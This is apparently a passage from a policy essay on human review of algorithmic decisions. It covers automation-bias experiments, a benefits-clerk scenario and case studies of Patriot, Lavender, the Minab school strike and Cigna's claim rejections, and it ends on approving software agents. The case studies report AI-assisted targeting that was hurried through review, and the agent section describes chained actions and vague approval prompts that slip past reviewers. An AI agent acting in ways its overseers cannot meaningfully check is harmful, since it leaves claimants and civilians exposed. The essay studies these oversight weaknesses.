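*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the main food-benefit programme in the United States, with an AI flagging likely payment errors and people correcting them. When reviewers looked only at flagged cases, cutting the AI's detection rate from 80% to 60% left 17 jurisdictions able to reach the study's target. The number was also 17 when the reviewers' success rate at correcting real errors was cut from 80% to 60% instead. Raising either rate to 100% increased the number to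 21. Poor correction therefore reduced the number of successful jurisdictions as much as poor detection did, though the correction rates were assumptions and not based on observing reviewers in the study.

Different contract terms affect different steps.

| Contract term | Step it could improve | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| The screen must show the claimant's file | Noticing | Useless to a clerk with no time to read it |
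| Maximum number of cases per clerk | Noticing | Gives her time but no information |
| Notice of every model update | Noticing | Must say what kinds of case may change |
| No penalty or extra paperwork for a rejection | Overriding | Does nothing about errors she has missed |
| A day's delay between approval and the stopped payment | Acting in time | Helps only if someone looks again |
| "A human must review each decision" | None for certain | The agency can comply with one click |

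The formula leaves out correct recommendations that a reviewer wrongly rejects. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some errors that the researchers had planted. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the mistakes when the AI was four points out, but 29% when it was two points out.

If the clerks performed equally well, they would object to about 53 of the 120 wrong recommendations and to 108 of the 1,080 correct ones. Two out of three objections would be mistaken. A manager who saw those figures might tell the clerks to trust the software, even though their objections would pick out wrong recommendations far more often than chance.

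In the benefits case, a mistaken objection costs the agency money, but the claimant keeps his payment. In other settings, a mistaken override can cause a disaster. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American warship USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct output from the ship's combat system.

### Why people approve a wrong recommendation

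Automation bias produces two kinds of error. If a clerk acts on a wrong "stop" from the software, she makes what psychologists call an error of commission. If she overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it, she makes an error of omission. Several ordinary habits of mind contribute to both.

One is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers often measure the influence of advice like this:

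weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are cancerous, then changes her answer to 40% after an AI suggests 60%, she has moved half the distance to the AI's estimate, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI's estimates influenced 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the share of cancer cells in 20 images without help, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimates available. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. The AI still influenced them when its estimate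 was poor, though less strongly.

A weight near one half is sensible if two advisers are about equally good and work independently. It is dangerous when the reviewer can't tell good advice from bad. The clerk also starts in a worse position than the pathologists because she sees "stop" before she has read anything, so she has no estimate of her own to defend.

Reviewers also pay less attention when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A clerk who has checked two hundred recommendations and found nothing wrong has learned that checking is usually wasted effort. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion article by Spatola (2026), describes a similar result from his own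 research. People who worked with systems that supplied direct answers relied on them more over time, and later found it harder to spot even obvious mistakes.

More accurate software can therefore make reviewers worse at noticing errors and still leave claimants better off. Suppose the developer improved the model so that only 12 of the 1,200 recommendations were wrong, and the clerks' chance of noticing an error fell from 0.4 to 0.2. The clerks would stop one or two errors, and ten or eleven would go out, compared with 90 before. But if a later update brought back the old errors, the clerks would let about 105 through until they became suspicious again.

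The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer mistakes. In the benefits office, a clerk can approve a suggestion with one click. If rejecting it requires a five-minute explanation, the clerk loses the time for four other cases, which colleagues may have to take on. Spatola argues that in such conditions it becomes socially and cognitively rational for the official to rely on the machine, even where it's bad for the public.

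Making people answer for their decisions can help, depending on what they answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked participants to do a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Participants who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. This supports naming a reviewer, provided she answers for accuracy. If the agency's monthly report counts only closed cases, the clerk is accountable for speed, and having her name on the file gives her little reason to check more carefully.

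### Experiments with a clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested time pressure most directly. Members of the American public, recruited online, prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by following a set of logical rules. An AI suggested a medicine and gave a short reason. Its suggestion was the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or inferior suggestions that a participant copied.

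In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a clock with a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle, although they could take longer. Among people who saw the AI's suggestion before they answered, overreliance was 41% without the clock and 59% with it. Average time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41.

Their accuracy barely changed, from 77% without time pressure to 74% with it. The AI was right often enough that copying it saved time with little loss of accuracy on average. People who had no AI did much worse under time pressure, dropping from 66% to 51%. A manager who watched only average accuracy would conclude that the AI had protected her staff from the effects of haste, and she would be largely right. But the extra copying harms the people the AI is wrong about, and she couldn't see that harm in the average.

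Overreliance was lower when participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. Under time pressure, it was 44% for this group and 59% for those who saw the suggestion first, and the group that answered first took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. An agency could adopt this order, but if its clerks needed a third more time, it would have to hire more of them or accept fewer cases.

An earlier experiment by the same team found a smaller effect. In it, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. Among those who saw the suggestion first, overreliance was 51% without the clock and 56% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. One reason seems to be that after a block against the clock, people kept working quickly when it disappeared. If clerks behave the same way, an agency that relaxes its targets after a busy month may not get careful review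 back at once.

Rosbach and colleagues gave pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. They counted how often an expert who had been right without help switched to a wrong answer that matched the AI's. An answer was right if it placed the image on the correct side of 25% cancer cells, a threshold that matters for a genetic test. The experts switched this way in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Half of the 38 switches happened under the countdown, so time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent.

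However, the mistakes seemed to become larger under the countdown. Among the switches, the experts' final estimates were wrong by 28 percentage points on average with the countdown and by 19 without it, but each average comes from only 19 cases, which varied widely. The evidence that reliance on the AI increased is firmer. Across all the experts' AI-assisted estimates, reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 means adopting the AI's answer completely.

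The AI also reduced these experts' average error, from about 14 points to 12 when they had time and from about 15 to 12 under the countdown. But when experts followed the AI across the 25% threshold, 38 correct judgements became wrong and only 29 wrong ones became correct. An AI can thus make estimates more accurate on average while worsening a particular decision on which a patient's treatment may depend.

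Other experiments have found effects in different directions. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people first answered alone and then had a limited time to reconsider after seeing the AI's answer. Shortening that time usually reduced their reliance on the AI. All these results would fit a simple explanation, that people in a hurry keep the first answer they have, whether it is the AI's or their own. The clerks see the software's answer first, so haste would probably make them more likely to approve it.

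### Whether people and AI do better together

A human reviewer can add errors to a machine's work as well as remove them, so the two together do not always beat the machine alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combining the two tended to lower performance where the AI alone was better than the person alone, and to raise it where the person was better.

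The false alarms explain how this can happen. Suppose the software is right in 1,080 of 1,200 cases. If the clerks correct 30 errors but wrongly reject 40 correct recommendations, the office makes ten more mistakes than the software would have made alone. The agency might still prefer the clerks' mistakes, since a wrongly continued payment does less harm than a wrongly stopped one. The meta-analysis used each experiment's own measure of performance, and these measures often give all mistakes equal weight.

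People also differ in how often they copy an AI's bad suggestions. When Swaroop and colleagues split their participants on this measure, the half who copied less did better with the AI than either the AI alone or people without it. The half who copied more did not consistently beat both. How often a person copied in the first half of the session predicted how often they copied in the second, but personality questionnaires predicted it poorly. An agency would probably learn more by observing its reviewers on test cases than by asking them about themselves.

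A study of legal work had more favourable results. Courts issue a default judgment when a defendant fails to respond to a claim, but someone should still check that the claim meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people alone, an AI assistant alone and people using the assistant. The unaided people did worse than the assistant on every requirement, while people using the assistant generally did better than both. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them. People and AI may work together better on this task than on predicting the future, because a reviewer can check each requirement against the papers in front of her. Checking whether a claimant still lives in the region is closer to this task than to predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, so the benefits agency has some reason to hope for similar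 results if its clerks have the file and enough time to check it.

AI explanations do not necessarily help reviewers. In a 2025 field experiment by Lane and colleagues at Harvard Business School, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked without AI, some received only its recommendations, and some also received written rationales. The rationales made evaluators more likely to comply but did not improve their choices over recommendations alone. A Stanford analysis cited by Spatola suggests that explanations work only if checking them is easier than doing the whole task and the reviewer has a reason to check. For example, a reviewer can easily check "Claimant has left the region" if the new address appears beside it. Without the address, the sentence mainly makes the recommendation sound more convincing.

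### How far the results apply to trained staff

Many participants in these experiments had no training in the task and no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the studies that found it had recruited online workers of this kind, for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found none had used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. When studies with experts and realistic tasks did find a bias, the evidence was much weaker. The number of studies is small, but the comparison suggests that some of the bias in the literature comes from low-paid participants who don't care about the task.

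Knowledge of AI may matter as well, although a little of it does not seem to help. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. The advice was sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake. If background caused the difference, a short introduction to AI could leave clerks more trusting than no course at all, but a survey taken at one time can't establish the cause.

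Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including courses on AI, may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it.

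The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds with no time limit, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to an AI's. The experiment therefore supports the more modest conclusion that reviewers who can do the task themselves are harder to mislead. It can't show how much the time limit mattered, because everyone had one.

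Unlike the public, the cadets switched more often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when testing was said to be still under way (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but they had decided at random whether the advice was right, so the cadets could not judge its accuracy from the description. Whether the same habit helped or did harm in a real office would depend on whether the supplier's claims about testing were true.

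The strongest evidence from real work comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which an algorithm supported some of the staff's decisions about which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Staff shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the algorithm. Grimon and Mills calculated that staff and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

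The trial involved a much more realistic task than the alien puzzles, and its results rule out any general claim that officials merely obey software. But the staff in the trial were deciding which families to investigate, and the algorithm added information to a judgement they were already making. The benefits clerks have 72 seconds to approve or reject a conclusion the software has already reached, so good results in the trial don't guarantee good results from the clerks.

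Laboratory experiments also simplify time pressure itself. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have too many cases, not because a clock is counting down. A countdown tests how people work during a few minutes of haste, whereas a clerk with a heavy caseload may be tired by the afternoon, behind with last week's work and worried about her targets. But she also knows her region, can ask a colleague, and may have met a claimant who lost his rent money. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most research on oversight is either theory or controlled studies with mostly artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to observe how people oversee AI at work. An agency therefore can't use a figure such as 7% or 59% from an experiment to predict its own errors.

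### Green's objection to human-oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, he argued that people are largely unable to perform the functions these policies give them. He also thought the policies did harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and to shift the blame to front-line staff, a risk the EDPS also warns about.

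The results from default judgments and child protection count against the first part of his argument, at least as a general rule, because some people with suitable tasks and support do catch an algorithm's mistakes. A defender of human review could add that a clerk who stops 30 of 120 errors saves 30 people from losing a payment, and that no one would have stopped those errors if the agency had dismissed her for missing the other 90.

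This reply does not refute Green's second point. The clerk's 30 corrections are a reason to keep her but not to buy software that makes 120 mistakes a day, and an agency can easily use her presence to justify the purchase. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. The ICO's test with deliberately misleading information could supply that evidence, provided the four clerks took it at their usual 72 seconds a case.

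## Fast approvals in practice: military targeting and insurance claims

Experiments cannot predict how many errors a benefits clerk with 72 seconds per case will miss. But some organisations have relied on hurried approvals, and part of what happened is public. Four cases are documented well enough to compare. American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, the Israeli army used software to select people to attack in Gaza, American forces bombed a school in Iran in 2026, and the US health insurer Cigna rejected medical claims in bulk.

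The source of the time pressure differed between cases. Events can set a deadline that an organisation can't move, as when a missile will land in a minute whatever the crew does. In other cases the organisation sets the deadline itself, through its staffing, its quotas or the date on which it starts an operation. It then bears more responsibility when a reviewer misses something, because it could have allowed more time.

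### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks flying objects, and its software classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. The crew can decide on each launch or let the system fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw a missile on their screen coming straight at them and fired, killing the jet's two airmen.

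The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the inquiry summary that the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004. They sent a coded radio signal that equipment on friendly aircraft is designed to answer, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked complete information about the air traffic around them.

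The inquiry also found causes that predated the war. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. If the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. That does not prove they should have waited, because a real missile could have killed them in the meantime and they had no good way to tell one from a false alarm.

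Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had falsely reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" but gave no order to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. The officer thought a person still had to approve the launch (a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms), when a person could only have prevented it (a switch).

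In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a review of the Patriot's performance in the war. The board reported that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also pointed to the large number of friendly aircraft. Allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the campaign in skies watched by about 60 Patriot units, which engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have concerned friendly aircraft. The Army had hardly prepared its crews for such false alarms.

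These inquiries made the armed forces explain what had happened, and they did so in terms of equipment, doctrine and training. The published British summary blames no individual in the crew or above it. The Army later changed the software and its procedures, but John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the shootings, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had done much less to change how it trained crews.

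### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Lavender is a computer system that Israeli military intelligence used in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, draws on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. According to the investigation, the system marked people it classed as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

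An officer then had to authorise each attack. One source said the review usually took about 20 seconds and was meant to confirm that the person was male (excerpted in Longreads, 2024). Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had picked someone. A source called B. recalled that officers made more checks at first and later relied on the machine (quoted in part by Common Dreams).

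Checking a person's sex could catch only one kind of mistake. The officers told Abraham that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be an error. But they also said the system could confuse a man with a militant who had the same name or had once owned the phone he used, and the check would not have caught that mistake.

Abraham reported that intelligence staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time, after which the army approved it for general use. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) thought the 10% error rate was arguably more disturbing than the 20 seconds. Testing a sample was sensible, and many organisations do not do it. The army could use the result to estimate how many names were wrong, but officers still had to find out which ones.

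One officer told The Guardian that he approved dozens of people a day as targets. Fifty approvals at 20 seconds each take less than 17 minutes. If the sample's error rate held, the system would have wrongly marked about five of those fifty people. In two hours, he could have spent more than two minutes on each person. He presumably had other duties, and Abraham's sources described superiors who demanded ever more targets. Even so, the checks may have been short less because of a lack of time than because of a judgement that longer ones were not worthwhile.

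At least one senior officer saw human review as an obstacle before the war. Under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S., the officer published a 2021 book on combining human and artificial intelligence that described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, as quoted by Progressive Hub. Abraham identified the officer as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit.

The army disputes most of this. In a reply that The Guardian published, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army could attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. The directives may well require such checks, and officers under pressure may still have skipped them. But the two accounts conflict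 over what Lavender was for, and outsiders can't inspect the system or its records.

The six officers described their own work and what they saw around them, which is not enough to establish how the army handled most approvals or which deaths followed from a wrong entry. Fortune (2024) noted that Abraham's magazine shared their accounts with The Guardian, so a second newsroom examined the testimony, but the witnesses were the same. Because the army denies that its officers approved attacks in this way, no commander has had to explain publicly why 20 seconds was enough.

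### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of how the school became a target is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies mainly on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

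US Central Command, which carried out the attack, used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan and coordinate attacks. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported that Maven also contains Anthropic's Claude model, which ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for attacking them. The school's land had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the main intelligence database still listed the site as military. That entry went into Maven with other possible targets, and Maven recommended the site for the first day.

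A target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders before a crew launches a weapon. The public does not know who approved the school as a target or how long each of them spent on it. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That does not mean anyone had only 86 seconds to check the school, because many people prepared targets at the same time and some of the work came earlier.

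Anyone who checked could have found ample evidence that the site was a school. Walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website. In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff had used seven-year-old imagery in which the school did not appear. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless the staff's imagery was older or less clear than the report suggests.

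The Pentagon also had specialists in reducing harm to civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of their units, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear from Bloomberg's reporting whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

Officials have confirmed the general use of AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI systems helped staff process large amounts of information quickly while humans made the final decisions on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although it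 is unclear why.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that military users often come to understand a tool differently from what its contract says. If all this is right, some of the staff believed that the software was checking the data while Palantir believed that the staff were, so each could trust the result because of a check that was not happening.

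Much of the rest is speculation. Nobody has shown that Claude ranked the school or drafted a justification for attacking it, and Anthropic could not directly see what the military did with its models on classified networks. There is also no evidence that Maven chose the school by itself. Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied Maven with old data. That is compatible with the account Bloomberg heard, since an outdated entry could have caused the mistake and misplaced trust in the software could have kept people from catching it.

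The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final call on the Minab strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) describes this as his own assessment. Even if he is right, that tells us little, since the benefits clerk also makes the final call on every payment she stops. It would be more useful to know what the person saw and whether anything prompted a second look at the site.

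After the attack, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. So it was possible to build the kind of check that some staff had wrongly assumed was already in place, but nobody had asked for it or supplied it in time.

The official findings have grown more severe since March, when a preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to a US missile and a "targeting error", as Turse (2026) recounted in *Pentagon Report*. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission concluded that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN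 mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Bloomberg's sources instead emphasised the old classification, though both explanations may be true.

The mission used interviews, satellite images, videos and an analysis of the munitions, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an article on the campaigning site YAC News. This evidence can establish what the missiles hit and what was visible from above, but only the Pentagon can document what Maven displayed to the people who approved the target.

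On 12 March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Hegseth whether staff had used AI to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon has given no public answer, citing its continuing investigation, although the officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to delay the findings until after the elections. In Bovens's terms, Congress is a forum that has asked for an account and not yet received one. Draft bills in both houses would force the Pentagon to hand over the report.

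### Cigna's doctors

Cigna used a program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which checked claims against a list of the diagnoses that Cigna accepted as grounds to pay for each test or treatment. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the program marked the claim for rejection, and a doctor employed by Cigna approved the rejection. Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

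In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published figures from Cigna's internal records. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way without opening the patients' files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with the 50,000 hours they would have needed to give each claim the ten minutes that a benefits clerk needs for a proper check. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that he could submit 50 rejections in ten seconds.

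One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, whose physician had ordered a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. He appealed, and after several months an outside reviewer found that the test had been justified. His medical history supported the test, but Cigna could issue the first rejection without anyone reading that history.

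Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx did not use AI and matched codes to speed up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments. It also argued that no patient lost care, because the review took place after treatment, but a patient could still have to pay the bill. Cigna appears to be right that PxDx was a simple program, but a list of codes was enough to reduce medical review to a click, so this problem can arise without advanced AI.

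A better defence of the company is that checking whether two codes match requires no medical training, and a computer can do it in a fraction of a second with fewer mistakes than a tired doctor. But if only the codes matter, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and the insurer has met a requirement for medical judgement only formally. If the patient's circumstances also matter, the doctor has to look at them.

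The 1.2 seconds is an average, so some doctors may have paused over unusual claims. It also doesn't measure how often the doctors were wrong. Successful appeals would be a poor measure of that, because most patients never appeal. When Cigna considered adding one test to the program, an internal estimate assumed that only about 5% of patients would appeal.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argue that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that signing a batch of rejections unread is not a decision. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The ruling therefore did not establish what Cigna's doctors did, and if the case settles, a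 court may never do so.

### Who set the pace

The table compares the cases on the points most relevant to responsibility. The entries for Lavender are based on the account of Abraham's sources, which the army disputes.

| Case | What set the pace | Evidence independent of the software | Who above the reviewer has answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | An apparent incoming missile | A radio signal that got no reply; no full picture of air traffic | The armed forces, through published inquiries |
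| Lavender | The army's approval rules and its demand for targets | Raw intelligence, which officers did not have to examine | Nobody in public |
| Minab | A schedule that the US government chose | Satellite images, a website, an analyst's note in a separate system | Nobody yet; the report is unpublished |
| Cigna | The company's workflow | The patient's file, which doctors did not open | The company, in the press and in court |

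One way to tell imposed haste from chosen haste is to ask what would have happened if the review had been slower. The Patriot crew might have been killed. Cigna would have spent more on doctors' salaries and perhaps paid more to patients, but the treatment was already over, so no one would have been harmed if a doctor had taken ten minutes to read a file. The insurance dispute belongs beside the three military cases because Cigna could not explain its speed as soldiers often can, by saying that the enemy left them no time. Yet Cigna's average review was far shorter than the Patriot crew's minute or the 20 seconds reported from Gaza.

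Whether the Minab strike had to be approved quickly is harder to judge. The Trump administration wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and surprise is a real military reason to hit many targets at once. But the United States decided when the war would begin. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets in an operation of choice is different from answering an attack with no time to plan. The school was a fixed site that had been in the database for years. Staff could have checked it in the months before the war, or held it back from the first day's strikes until someone had.

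Even the Patriot crew's one-minute deadline was only partly outside the Army's control. Nobody could have lengthened it for a real missile, but the Army had years to narrow the software's criteria and teach crews about false alarms, and it could have waited to activate the battery until the communications equipment arrived. Waiting would have left troops with less protection in the meantime, so it was not an easy choice. Commanders can't remove a deadline set by an incoming missile, but they can do a great deal beforehand to influence what a reviewer knows when facing one.

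More time would have helped in some of these cases more than in others. A Cigna doctor with ten minutes could have opened the file, and an officer in Gaza with more time could have looked at the raw intelligence. But an American analyst with an extra hour might still have read the same outdated entry in the main database, because the 2019 note was in a different one. At Central Command, linking the two databases might have saved more lives than a longer review.

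These four cases cannot show how often quick approvals fail. They became public because people died, or because someone leaked records or went to court. When an officer spots a mistake in 20 seconds, nobody dies and nobody has a reason to leak records or sue. The sources also differ in what they can prove. Leaked records can establish a pattern inside an organisation, but explaining it can take anonymous witnesses, who can't be cross-examined. The Patriot inquiries had access to crews and equipment, but the institutions being investigated ran the British inquiry and commissioned the American one.

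The reviewers' superiors decided how much time the reviewers would have and which evidence they would see. Where the haste was a choice, the superiors also had time to think about that decision. It would therefore be wrong to start with the officer or doctor who clicked to approve when assigning accountability, even if some of them should have objected. The people who set the pace have said very little in public. However, a former Cigna official who helped devise PxDx told ProPublica that his colleagues had suspected the idea might be in a legal grey area, so they sent it to the company's lawyers, who approved it.

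## Software agents that act before anyone approves

Cigna's doctors had to click before a rejection took effect, but a software agent can take many actions before anyone approves them. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by operating other software, such as a database, an email account or a web browser. It chooses each action based on the result of the previous one, so nobody writes out the steps in advance.

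Suppose the benefits agency bought an agent, and an officer typed, "Update the records of everyone who moved this month." The agent might look up 200 people in the population register, change their files, send letters and stop some payments. If it took 600 actions in an hour and the officer had to approve them all in that time, she would have six seconds for each, compared with the 72 seconds per case that the four clerks had.

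### What a person can approve, and when

| What the officer approves | What she knows at that point | What she can still prevent or undo |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | What she wants, but not how the agent will do it | Everything, until the agent starts |
| Every action | The proposed action, often without its purpose or effect | That action, but not always the earlier ones |
| Selected actions | The actions that a rule or another program picked out | Those actions; the others have already happened |
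| The record afterwards | What the agent did, if the log is complete | Only what is reversible |

A benefits agency can restore an overwritten file from a backup, but it can't unsend a letter telling a man he has lost his benefit. It could therefore let a software agent prepare drafts freely but require approval before the agent sends a letter or stops a payment.

People who use agents at work combine these kinds of approval. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Practitioners set limits beforehand, watched some of the work as it happened and reviewed results afterwards. How closely they checked depended on the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Developers also influence when an agent needs approval. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that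 an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capabilities. A developer can make an agent wait for permission before it stops the first of forty payments, even if it could stop them all unaided.

Even if the officer approves every action, she may not be able to judge each one properly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Suppose the officer lets the agent copy the names of claimants under investigation into a spreadsheet for the agency's own use. Forty actions later, she lets it upload a spreadsheet to the company that prints the agency's letters. Each action looks ordinary, but together they reveal to an outside company who is under investigation. She would notice only if she remembered the first action and realised that it was the same spreadsheet.

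The approval prompt may also conceal what an action does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 31 of these, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might show a short, routine-looking command but not the contents of the script it runs. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some reports involved both problems.

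### How people respond to approval prompts

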